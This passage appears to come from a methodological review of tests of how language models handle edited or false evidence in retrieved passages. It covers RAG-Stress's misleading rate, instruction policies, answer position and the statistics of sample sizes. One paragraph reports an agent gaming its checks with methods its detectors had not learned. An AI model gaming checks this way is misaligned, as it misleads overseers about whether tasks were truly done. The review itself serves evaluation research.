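| Better | No change | Worse | It copies from the passage more readily |
| No change | No change | No change | The training failed, or the model memorized its examples |

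Training on changed names and holding out changed years makes the test too easy, because copying the answer from the passage works for both. Holding out deletions makes it harder, but the correct response to a deletion is to abstain, and a model never trained to abstain may fail for that reason alone. To prevent this, the training set can include abstentions of another kind, such as questions paired with a passage about a similar building.

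A third model, trained on every type, shows how much of the possible gain carried over:

share carried over = (left out − untrained) / (all types − untrained).

If the untrained model handles 30% of deletions correctly, the model trained on every edit type except deletions handles 45%, and the model trained on every type handles 80%, then 15 points carried over from the other types to deletions, which is 30% of the 50-point gain from training on every type. All the training sets should be the same size, and the researcher should leave out each type in turn, since any single type could be unrepresentative.

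No published study appears to have trained a question-answering model on some kinds of edited document and then tested it on a kind left out of training. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) comes closest, but it studies a program that ranks search results. It trained the program to handle three kinds of misleading question, then trained versions that each left out one kind, keeping the amount of training the same. Leaving out questions with a false premise lowered the score on such questions from 50.2% to 45.4%. Leaving out questions that reflect a user's mistaken belief lowered the score on those from 53.5% to 45.2%. Training on each of these kinds therefore improved the score on that kind, but we can't calculate how much training on the other kinds helped without the untrained program's scores on the same questions.

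Other results are mixed. The conflict detector that Chen and colleagues trained on swapped names missed most conflicts of a different kind. But *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, found that training for one family of measures improved scores on another in 40 of 48 cases, though the gains varied widely in size. Because that paper studied written reasoning rather than documents, it is only weak evidence that such training can have wider effects.

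### The same passage, opposite answers

Researchers disagree about whether to train models to follow false passages or reject them. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual passages, to teach models to follow the passage. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses part of the same dataset to teach models to reject false passages and answer from memory. A model trained for one goal would tend to fail a test of the other.

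The second paper also varied the share of wrong passages in training. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B gave the true answer.

| Wrong passages in training | Accuracy with a correct passage | Accuracy with a wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 73.8% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 75.1% | 43.9% |

The paper argues that the model did not simply learn how often passages are wrong. The middle column supports this, because a model that had become suspicious of all passages should have done worse with correct ones. But in the last column, the model's resistance still depended heavily on the training mix. It gained less than 4 points when 1% of the training passages were wrong, and 30 points when 50% were.

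A high follow rate after such training may mean only that the developer and the tester chose the same rule for conflicts. The developer should state that rule, and the tester should include it in the test prompt.

### Training for the skill or for the test

There is a good case for training on edited evidence. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* explains that when the model can already answer most training examples from memory, fine-tuning strengthens its tendency to do so. Training on passages that contradict its memory makes it use the text instead. If users complain that a product ignores their documents, it would be odd to forbid its developer from training the model to correct this. The 2021 Natural Questions study also found that training on substituted names raised accuracy on some unedited questions, which benefits users regardless of its effect on the test.

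Training with several kinds of change seems to work better than training with one. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Meng, 2026), an earlier version of the PCCC-RL work, computed credit from four kinds of change to the agent's steps: deleting a step, paraphrasing it, substituting evidence and altering a tool's output. With all four, the agent succeeded at 78.9% of its tasks, compared with 74.7% to 75.6% with any one alone. It also gamed its checks less often using methods that its detectors had not learned to recognize in training (6.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% to 10.8%). Because these were changes to actions, the results support varied training in general more than any particular set of document edits.

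Training on pairs is another way to discourage a model from always answering or always abstaining. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gives a model each question once with enough evidence and once without. When there is enough evidence, a correct answer gets the highest reward, and a wrong answer gets more than an abstention. When there is too little, only an abstention gets a reward. A model that always does the same thing therefore does badly on one version of every question. But the researchers made the training pairs with the same procedure as their test, PFaithBench, so a better score on that test would be good evidence that the training worked on such pairs and weaker evidence that it worked on passages edited in other ways.

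The objection to "training to the test" is therefore an objection to how people interpret the score. The same is true of the multiple-choice practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied. A developer who trains on edits can deal with most of the problem by publishing the edit types, the sources of the passages and the rule for conflicts. Testers can then compare systems on edit types that the developer did not use. If a developer trains on every type that testers can think of, no type is left to hold out. But if the system handles all of them on new documents, and still ignores the Las Vegas passage, it would be difficult to argue that it had learned only one kind of edit.

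## Varying instructions, position and wording: RAG-Stress

After choosing the edits, a tester still has to decide what the model should be told to do when a document contradicts its memory, how to word those instructions, and where in the passage to put the edited sentence. RAG-Stress, published in October 2026, measures how much each of these choices changes the result. People checked 1,000 edits by hand for this test.

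For each question, Zhou and colleagues prepared the original passage and an edited one that supports a replacement answer. They then ran every combination of three settings:

- the original or the edited evidence;
- a *strict* policy, which makes the documents the main source of truth even if they seem mistaken, or a *soft* policy, which lets the model prefer its own knowledge when they contradict well-known facts;
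- the answer near the beginning, in the middle or near the end of the passage.

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 prompts per question. In one case, Llama 3 8B answered "Tomb Raider" without any documents. Given a passage edited to support "Uncharted", it kept its answer under the soft policy and changed it under the strict one.

Zhou and colleagues changed the answer's position by moving the whole sentence that contains it, and kept the documents in the same order. This can make a passage read a little oddly, because a sentence about "the first building" may come before the sentence that introduces the institute it belonged to.

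RAG-Stress tested fifteen systems: seven large models run through an API, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents trained with reinforcement learning. Every system received the same fixed passages, so the agents could not search for better ones. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA, which pairs questions with text from a search engine.

### The misleading rate

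Zhou and colleagues first asked each model every question without documents. The *misleading rate* uses only the questions it answered correctly:

misleading rate = questions where the model then gives the replacement answer / questions it answered correctly closed-book.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly closed-book. With the edited passages, it gives the replacement answer to 160 of those 800, so its misleading rate is 20%. If it also gives the replacement answer to 150 of the other 200, its follow rate over all the questions is 31%. The misleading rate excludes those 150 questions because the model had no correct closed-book answer for the passage to change.

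The misleading rate also leaves out other kinds of harm. If an edited passage leads the model to give a third answer, accuracy falls but the misleading rate does not rise. The rate also excludes replies that contain both the original and the replacement answer.

A model could have given the replacement answer without reading the edit. In a separate test of 500 TriviaQA questions, Zhou and colleagues checked how often models gave the replacement answers when shown the original passages. Two 8-billion-parameter models did so at most 0.3% of the time, so the edit explains nearly all the replacement answers given for edited passages.

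### The gap between the policies

The misleading rate was higher under the strict policy in all 135 comparisons (fifteen systems, three question sets and three positions). Averaged over systems and positions, the gap was 10.9 percentage points on SearchQA, 11.8 on TriviaQA and 13.5 on HotpotQA. For GPT-5.6 on TriviaQA, with the answer near the beginning, the rate was 20.4% under the strict policy and 7.9% under the other.

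| Systems, TriviaQA | Strict policy | Soft policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven API models | 21.9% | 9.8% | 12.2 points |
| Four open models | 37.0% | 24.5% | 12.5 points |
| Four search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% | 10.5 points |

The gaps are similar but not equally important to a developer. Changing the instruction cuts the rate by more than half for the API models but by only about a fifth for the search agents, which still give up more than a third of their correct answers when the prompt tells them to trust their own knowledge. Reinforcement learning on search tasks may have taught the agents to rely on whatever the search returns, but these agents differ from the other systems in too many ways to be sure.

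Testing only with the original passages would not have revealed these effects. On TriviaQA, switching policies changed each group's average accuracy with unedited evidence by half a point or less. The choice of policy makes little difference when the documents support the answer the model would give without them.

The direction of the gap is unsurprising, since the strict policy requires this behaviour. The direction was also the same for all fifteen systems on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. The size of the gap for any one system at one position is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues give no margins of error for the full comparison and some of the figures vary oddly. For example, under the strict policy, Kimi-K3's accuracy with unedited TriviaQA passages rose from 89.3% when the answer was in the middle to 98.0% when it was near the end. Under the soft policy, it rose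 by less than 2 points.

### Where the answer stands in the passage

On average, a replacement answer misled the fifteen systems most often when it was near the end of the passage and least often when it was in the middle. The table gives the rates under the strict policy. The positions ranked in the same order under the soft policy.

| Questions | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.4% | 30.3% | 37.0% |
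| HotpotQA | 35.8% | 32.8% | 41.3% |
| SearchQA | 29.3% | 26.9% | 35.0% |

Not every model follows this pattern. GPT-5.6's rates on TriviaQA were 20.4%, 20.7% and 19.9%, so position made almost no difference to it there.

Zhou and colleagues checked the order with 300 questions on each of two models, comparing the replies to the same question at different positions. The models had answered 220 and 198 of the questions correctly closed-book. These are the differences under the strict policy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

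| Comparison | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| End minus middle | 10.9 (4.5 to 17.7) | 9.6 (2.5 to 16.7) |
| End minus beginning | 6.8 (0.5 to 13.6) | 7.1 (0.5 to 13.6) |
| Beginning minus middle | 4.1 (−1.8 to 10.5) | 2.5 (−4.5 to 9.6) |

The end was therefore the most misleading position for both models, although the interval for its difference from the beginning only just excluded zero. The data don't show whether the beginning is worse than the middle. Under the soft policy, which lets the model use its own knowledge, every interval included zero. Position may still matter there, because the intervals are wide enough to include a difference of 10 points.

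Late text may also not always be more persuasive. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5 27B on multiple-choice questions that it reliably answered correctly, adding a note that named a wrong option. When the note only stated the wrong answer, it led to errors 21.7% of the time when placed after the options and 10.9% when placed in the system message, before the question. When the note also gave a persuasive but false argument, the pattern reversed, and the error rate was 67.2% with the note just before the question and 40.4% with it after the options.

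These were notes rather than retrieved documents, and Ni studied only one model, but the result suggests that the effect of position depends on what the text contains. RAG-Stress changes one assertion in a passage, so its edits are closer to bare claims than to arguments. A tester whose edited documents argue for the false answer should measure the position effect again.

### Paraphrases and random seeds

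Zhou and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each policy and ran them on the same 300 questions with the same two models. One strict paraphrase, for example, calls the documents the "primary authority" instead of the "primary source of truth".

| Version | Model A: strict, soft | Gap | Model B: strict, soft | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.3%, 18.6% | 10.8 | 38.2%, 28.9% | 9.3 |
| First paraphrase | 31.0%, 19.4% | 11.6 | 37.2%, 29.3% | 7.9 |
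| Second paraphrase | 28.9%, 17.7% | 11.2 | 36.4%, 28.7% | 7.8 |

No rate changed by more than 1.8 points, and no gap changed by more than 1.6 points. The intervals for the changes in the gap all include zero, but they are also consistent with a change of up to about 4 points.

Random sampling also had little effect on the misleading rate. Six systems answered the TriviaQA questions with five different seeds at a temperature of 0.7, so their replies could vary. The standard deviation of the misleading rate across seeds was at most 1.6 points. GPT-5.6's rate was 21.2% under the strict policy (standard deviation 0.9) and 10.1% under the soft one (standard deviation 0.7). Individual answers may have changed more often than these averages suggest.

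Changing the rule in a prompt, even by a few words, can have a far larger effect than paraphrasing it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models the same 100 questions, each with a sentence stating a wrong answer. One prompt told them to use only the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge instead. The models almost always gave the document's answer under the first prompt. Under the second, the rate ranged from 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek V3).

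These gaps of 29 to 94 points are much larger than those in RAG-Stress, probably in part because the two instructions are more extreme. The strict policy in RAG-Stress makes the documents the main source but still leaves some room for other sources. The questions also differ, and Jeripity Venkata did not limit them to ones the models could answer closed-book.

How the prompt describes a source can matter in the same way. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, told four models that someone else had chosen a particular wrong option. The models gave up 41.1% of the answers they had previously got right when the prompt attributed the choice to a subject expert, and 12.5% when it attributed the choice to "most people who saw this question". In Ni's experiment, replacing "another participant" with an authority raised errors by more than 10 points, but switching between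 two authorities, a professor and the session organiser, changed them by less than 2.

### Where to spend the budget

On this evidence, anyone repeating RAG-Stress should test both policies and put the answer near the end of some passages and in the middle of others. One wording of each policy would probably be enough, and so would one seed if only the average rate matters. The money saved could pay for more questions.

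Three wordings, two policies, three positions and two versions of the evidence make 36 requests per question, or 10,800 for 300 questions. With one wording and two positions, each question needs only 8 requests, so 10,800 requests cover 1,350 questions.

These priorities may not suit another test. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on many prompts with the same meaning. They varied the phrasing and the format, such as the spacing and the labels on the answer options. The models' scores often overlapped so much that someone could have picked a prompt to support a particular ranking. The number of prompts needed for a stable average depended on the model and the question set.

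Lior and colleagues recommend finding that number with a cheap model before testing expensive ones. They run the cheap model with 100 prompts, then look for the smallest random sample of prompts whose average score is usually within 1 percentage point of the average over all 100. In their tests, the number that was enough for Llama 3.1 8B was also enough for the much stronger Llama 3.3 70B. A similar pilot could compare positions, policies and seeds on a small set of questions.

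In RAG-Stress, Llama 3 8B's misleading rate on TriviaQA differed by about 25 points between the main comparison and the separate test of 500 questions, which is more than any of the planned differences. Under the strict policy, the rate was 38% in the main comparison and 64.5% in the separate test. Under the soft policy, it was 26% and 50.5%. The gap between the policies was similar in both (12.3 and 14.0 points).

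The separate test used a compressed version of the model, shorter passages and different questions. It also took its distracting passages from unrelated questions and rejected any that contained the original answer. In the main comparison, finding the original answer elsewhere in the evidence could have helped the model resist the edit, but the tests differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. A pilot would benefit from including a second way of building the evidence.

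### Which source should win

The name "misleading rate" implies that the model should have kept its original answer, which is reasonable under the soft policy. Under the strict policy, the model that answered "Uncharted" followed the prompt, and NQ-Swap would count its reply as a success. GPT-5.6's 20.4% then looks like a low follow rate on facts it knew, and its 7.9% under the soft policy looks like good judgement.

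The right reading depends on the product. If a lease gives a notice period of 45 days, an assistant that answers from the lease should say 45, even if most leases in its training data give 30. An assistant that reads web pages should not tell a user that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1894 just because one page gives that date. A test therefore has to state which source should take precedence, put that rule in the prompt, and score the replies by it.

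A model can also trust documents too much on one task and too little on another. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 passages that agreed or disagreed with its beliefs. When asked to answer from its own knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. When asked to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. A test with only the first task would have suggested that the model should trust documents less, and a test with only the second would have suggested that it should trust them more.

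Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule can be best everywhere, because the right choice depends on how often the documents are correct. If that share is π, the average score of a fixed rule is

π × (score with correct documents) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong documents).

A system's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. On this test, methods that followed the documents typically scored around 70 when the documents were right and −65 when they were wrong. The model without documents scored close to zero because it was right about as often as it was wrong. With these figures, following the documents scores 56.5 if 90% of them are correct and −24.5 if only 30% are. It scores about the same as answering without documents when a little under half of them are correct.

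The misleading rate counts only cases where the model's own answer is right and the document is wrong, so a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score. To choose a policy for real users, a developer also needs results from cases where the model is wrong and the document could correct it.

Zhou and colleagues measured this in their separate test. On questions it had answered wrongly closed-book, Llama 3 8B gave the right answer 72.4% of the time under the soft policy and 70.4% under the strict one when shown the original passages. For Qwen3 8B the figures were 72.9% and 73.0%. The strict policy brought no clear improvement, and it raised the misleading rate by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen. The soft policy therefore seems better for these two models and this kind of trivia, but that would not justify using it for the lease, where the document is right by definition.

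Both policies also required a single short answer, so a model that detected the conflict had no good way to report it. In EviScope, reporting the conflict is the expected reply when two documents disagree.

### Why the misleading rate is a poor basis for rankings

Each model's misleading rate covers a different set of questions. On the 1,000 English medical questions, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly closed-book and Mistral 7B answered 541. GPT-5.6's set probably includes many hard questions that Mistral's leaves out, and a model may be easier to mislead on a question it only just got right.

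Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and that, among the questions any given model knows the answer to, an edited passage misleads it on 10% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones.

| | Known easy questions | Known hard questions | Misled | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 500 | 400 | 50 + 160 = 210 | 210/900 = 23% |
| Weaker model | 450 | 50 | 45 + 20 = 65 | 65/500 = 13% |

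The stronger model looks almost twice as easy to mislead, although the two behave identically on any question that both can answer.

Ravikiran and Vohra found that difficulty has this kind of effect. They counted a question as easy if the three other models all answered it correctly, and as hard if none did. On English questions, models gave up their correct answers in 6.6% of easy cases and 27.8% of hard ones, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. A model may also have guessed the correct answer to a hard multiple-choice question, in which case it had no knowledge for the false claim to override.

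Which of two models does better can depend on whether the rate counts only questions the model first answered correctly. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the suggested wrong option slightly less often than GPT-5.4 (20.8% versus 21.4%). Among questions that each had first answered correctly, Claude chose it more often (14.2% versus 10.1%).

The conclusion is still fairly safe for some pairs of models. GPT-5.6's misleading rate on the English medical questions under the strict policy was 21.4%, compared with 44.2% for Mistral, and the harder questions in GPT-5.6's set should have raised its rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was closer, at 23.6% on 889 questions. It and GPT-5.6 must have answered at least 801 of the same questions correctly. If they share exactly that many, GPT-5.6's rate on the shared questions could be anywhere from 10.5% to 24.4%, and DeepSeek's from 15.2% to 26.2%,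 so either model could have the lower misleading rate.

Comparing models only on shared questions removes this problem and can noticeably change the results. In the separate test, Llama answered 338 of the 500 questions correctly closed-book and Qwen answered 259, and both were correct on 232. Restricting the comparison to those 232 questions raised the gap between the policies from 14.0 to 17.7 points for Llama but only from 9.7 to 9.9 for Qwen.

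However, the shared set shrinks with every model added, and the questions that remain are mostly easy. Mistral answered only 368 of the 1,000 Chinese medical questions correctly, so a comparison of all fifteen systems could use at most those 368. Testers with many models can instead compare them in pairs and publish each model's number of correct closed-book answers beside its misleading rate.

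## How many questions, variants and runs: a repeated-run study

Suppose a tester can collect at most 1,000 answers from a model. They could ask 1,000 questions once each, ask 200 questions five times each, or ask each of 200 questions with five differently edited passages. These plans measure the follow rate with very different precision.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one that built RAG-Stress) measured what repeated runs add to a score. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, with each of two prompts. LeetCode's own judge accepted or rejected each of the 15,840 programs.

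### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

A score can be too high because the test happened to contain questions that suit the model, or because the model happened to answer well on the day. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of getting a particular question right. One run scores 1 or 0, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *R* runs divides that variance by *R*. But *p* also differs from question to question, and repeating the same questions does nothing about that. For *N* independently chosen questions,

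variance of the score = (between-question variance + run variance / *R*) / *N*.

Here the between-question variance is the variance of *p* across questions, and the run variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The standard error is the square root of the result.

For GPT-4.1 under the more detailed prompt, Zhou, Wen and colleagues estimated a between-question variance of 0.188 and a run variance of 0.055. With these values, the formula gives the following precision, in percentage points.

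| Design | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 99 questions, one run | 5.0 | ±9.7 |
| 99 questions, five runs | 4.5 | ±8.8 |
| 99 questions, unlimited runs | 4.4 | ±8.5 |
| 198 questions, one run | 3.5 | ±6.9 |

Doubling the number of questions narrows the confidence interval more than any number of repeated runs. Unlimited repeats would narrow it by only 14% for the median model in the study and by 23% for the most variable one. Repeats add little because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

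A new question usually costs more than a new answer, and this makes repeats more attractive. For a fixed budget, Zhou, Wen and colleagues give the best number of runs per question as

√(run variance × cost of a question / (between-question variance × cost of an answer)).

On their problems, the run variance was about 0.28 times the between-question variance. If it costs $5 to write and check a question and one cent to generate an answer, the best number of runs per question is √(0.28 × 500), or about 12. The exact number hardly matters, because using five runs and spending the savings on more questions would widen the interval by less than 1%.

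### What a second run adds

Zhou, Wen and colleagues still recommend two or three runs, because one run can't separate the two kinds of variance. For example, two models might each solve 60 of 100 problems on the first run, A because it always solves the same 60 and B because it has a 60% chance of solving each problem. On a second run, A would repeat every result, while B's result would change on about 48 problems (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 100). Repeating the test is therefore very useful for B but useless for A.

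The run variance is half the share of questions on which two runs disagree. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the input, GPT-6.1 Sol's correctness changed on 3% of control questions, which implies a run variance of roughly 0.015. If the model scored 80%, the total variance of a single answer would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which 0.145 would come from differences between questions. Unlimited repeats would then narrow the interval by about 5%.

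Such estimates are rough. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used two or three runs on half their problems to predict the largest factor by which repeats could reduce the variance on the other half. Their predictions were off by about 0.2 to 0.3 on average, while the median factor was only 1.34. A small pilot can therefore show whether repeats would help very little or a lot, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from a slightly larger one.

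Repeats can also help find bad items. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026) measure each question's difficulty by its share of correct answers, which helps detect errors in the test. In an evidence-editing test, if a strong model fails an item on every run, the passage may be hard or the edit may be broken. A person should check such items, but the tester should choose them using a model outside the comparison, to avoid the bias of selective rechecking.

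### Code at temperature 0.3 is not grounding

The 14% figure comes from programming problems, which didn't require the models to choose between a document and memory. Zhou, Wen and colleagues also requested a low temperature of 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it, which makes a model's answers more repeatable. They warn that repeated runs would help more on a test with more problems of middling difficulty for the model. A test built from edited passages may fit that description if a model's answers often switch between the passage and what it remembers.

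Temperature changes how much of the total variance repeats can remove. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do. Most of the error in the comparisons came from variation between answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total error was about the same at both temperatures.

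*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example of how that can happen. Suppose a model's probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The between-question variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6, a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it either always passes or always fails each question. The run variance falls to zero, but the between-question variance rises to 1/4. The single-run score is no more precise than before, and repeats can no longer improve it. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Testing a product at the temperature its users will get also makes sense.

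The formula assumes that answers succeed or fail independently, which may not hold for systems that use tools. An hour-long search outage, for example, can spoil many answers in the same run. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than they would if answers were independent, especially for agents. Testers of search agents should therefore spread their repeats over time and compare the scores of whole runs.

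### Adding variants to the formula

An evidence-editing test can also have several variants of each question, such as passages that give the last year of the Ostby ferry as 1981, 1986 and 1969. A model may follow one of these and not another. With *V* variants per question and *R* runs per variant,

variance of the score = (question variance + variant variance / *V* + run variance / (*V* × *R*)) / *N*.

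Suppose the three variances are 0.10 for questions, 0.04 for variants and 0.04 for runs. They add up to 0.18, which is about right for a model with a follow rate of 76%, since 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18. Here is what 1,000 answers can buy:

| Questions | Variants per question | Runs per variant | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 5 | √((0.10 + 0.04 + 0.008) / 200) | 2.7 points |
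| 200 | 5 | 1 | √((0.10 + 0.008 + 0.008) / 200) | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | √((0.10 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 500) | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | √((0.10 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 1,000) | 1.3 points |

Asking 200 questions only once would give a standard error of 3.0 points, so the 800 extra answers in the top row lower it by only 0.3 points. Adding variants lowers the error more than repeating the same ones, because each new variant is also a new run. Adding questions lowers it the most, because each new question also brings a new variant and a new run.

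Testers do not always have that many questions. In *MemoReason*, each question took about ten minutes of human work, while a program could produce more variants of it. If a tester has only 200 good questions, five variants of each are a better use of the remaining budget than five runs of each.

This calculation treats the variants of a question as interchangeable draws, like the three ferry years. Deletions and replacements are not interchangeable, so each edit type needs its own score and margin of error. A joint score such as EviScope's also needs every version of each question, even if the formula gives a smaller number.

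*MGSM-Pro* (2026) recommends five versions of each question, based on a test of school mathematics in several languages. The intervals were about twice as wide with three versions as with five, and four of the top ten models changed rank between three and five versions. Going from five to ten changed the ranking little. The changes in rank are better evidence for using at least five versions than the narrower intervals are. If the intervals were computed by applying the standard small-sample formula to each version's overall score, the formula itself would halve them, because it widens intervals when there are too few scores to estimate the spread well.

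### Questions about the same document

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but tests often ask several questions about one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The test was therefore only as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions (9,622 / 3.05²).

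If every document has *m* questions, and the results of two questions about the same document have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

*MemoReason* has 12 questions about each of 100 texts. With a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, the factor would be 2.1, and the 1,200 questions would be equivalent to about 570 independent ones. The loss is much larger when there are few documents. At the same correlation, 1,000 questions are equivalent to only about 92 independent ones if they cover 10 documents, but about 910 if they cover 500.

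Testers can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole documents, a method used in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free software library for comparing models. With 100 documents, the program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and includes every question, variant and run from each. It then calculates the score and repeats this process thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of those scores.

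This works badly with very few documents. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that such corrections still underestimate the error when there are few sources. The paper also cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate the correlation well, so a pilot may not help either.

Paraphrases and repeated runs of the same question are also not independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests for changes in a model's behavior with 30 questions in six paraphrases each, but counts only the 30 questions as independent.

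In the programming study, treating GPT-4.1's 495 runs as independent results would give a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide for its score on new problems of the same kind, because the study has only 99 problems. An interval 4.1 points wide is enough for its true average on those same 99 problems, because the choice of problems no longer adds error. Readers of an evidence-editing test usually want to know how a system will handle other documents, so they need the wider interval.

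### Why more questions don't fix the wording

All the questions in a test usually share one set of instructions. If that wording happens to lower the follow rate by 2 points, it lowers it by about 2 points whether the test has 100 questions or 100,000. The variance from the choice of wording therefore has its own term:

variance of the score = wording variance / number of wordings + variance from questions, variants and runs.

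Suppose a model's follow rate varies across wordings of the same instruction with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With the variances above, the total errors are as follows.

| Design, one answer per question | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one wording | √(1.5² + 1.34²) = 2.0 points |
| 10,000 questions, one wording | √(1.5² + 0.42²) = 1.6 points |
| 1,000 questions, split among five wordings | √(1.5²/5 + 1.34²) = 1.5 points |

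Splitting 1,000 questions at random among five wordings gives a slightly more precise result than asking 10,000 questions with one wording. It needs no more answers than asking the same 1,000 questions with one wording.

Wording matters less in a small test, because the sampling error is larger. In the RAG-Stress check with about 200 known questions per model, the sampling error was around 3 points, and the rates under three wordings had a standard deviation of about 1 point. Including that variation would raise the total error to about 3.2 points, so using one wording was reasonable. In a test of 10,000 questions, the same variation would be the main source of error.

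*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how a large sample can make an interval misleading. Messing used language models to judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, and took the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value. A 95% interval based on one judge and one wording contained that value reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around the result of that particular judge and wording.

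The choice of judge can matter more than the wording. On 141 replies from a safety test, Messing found that differences between three judge models caused 44% of the variance in the average score, while wording on its own caused less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings halved the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These results may not apply to a grounding test with short answers, where string matching can replace the judge.

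The wordings also have to include the same instructions. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, accuracy under four wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. If Messing had included that wording and marked those replies wrong, the share of the variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. In a grounding test, a wording that omits permission to abstain would cause the same kind of problem on deletions.

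### How many questions a comparison needs

To find out whether one system follows evidence better than another, or whether a new prompt helps, a tester should ask the same questions under both conditions and compare the results question by question. If both fail on a hard passage, the difference between their scores is unaffected.

Suppose one system passes and the other fails on 15% of the questions, and one is really 5 points better. It then wins on 10% of the questions and loses on 5%. Scoring each question as 1, 0 or −1 gives a variance of about 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the tester needs about

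(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.05² = 470 questions.

This is a simple case of a formula that Miller gives. With 470 questions, the expected result is 47 wins and about 23 losses. If the systems answered separate sets of questions and scored 80% and 85%, each would need about 900 questions. With the paired design, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,900 questions, while 40 questions would be enough only to detect a difference of about 17 points or more. If the questions share documents, the required numbers of questions must be multiplied by the factor from the previous calculation, using the correlation between the *differences* on questions about the same document.

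Repeated runs narrow the interval more for a paired comparison than for a single score. Suppose two systems each have a between-question variance of 0.14 and a run variance of 0.04, and question difficulty has a correlation of 0.9 between the systems. For the difference between their scores, the question variance shrinks to 2 × 0.14 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.028, while the run variance doubles to 0.08. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for the difference by about half, compared with 12% for either score alone.

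In more than a hundred thousand comparisons between models, Wang found that the variation between repeated answers usually exceeded the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems would have to differ by 11 points to show a significant difference if the tester did not pair their results by problem. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and adding enough repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang did not correct for related questions, and none of the results come from edited evidence. New questions are still better than repeats if they take no more effort to obtain than extra answers, but when the set of questions is fixed, repeats are a sensible way to compare two similar systems.

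Kaplan adds a check that compares a model with itself. A tester can run the same system twice under different labels and analyze the results as if they came from two systems. If the analysis regularly finds a difference, the calculation or the procedure is faulty.

### Rankings are less certain than they look

A ranking contains many comparisons, often between systems with similar scores. In the programming study, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models were too close to separate with 95% confidence. *ReasonBENCH* also reports that scores from repeated runs often vary enough to change the order of models and methods.

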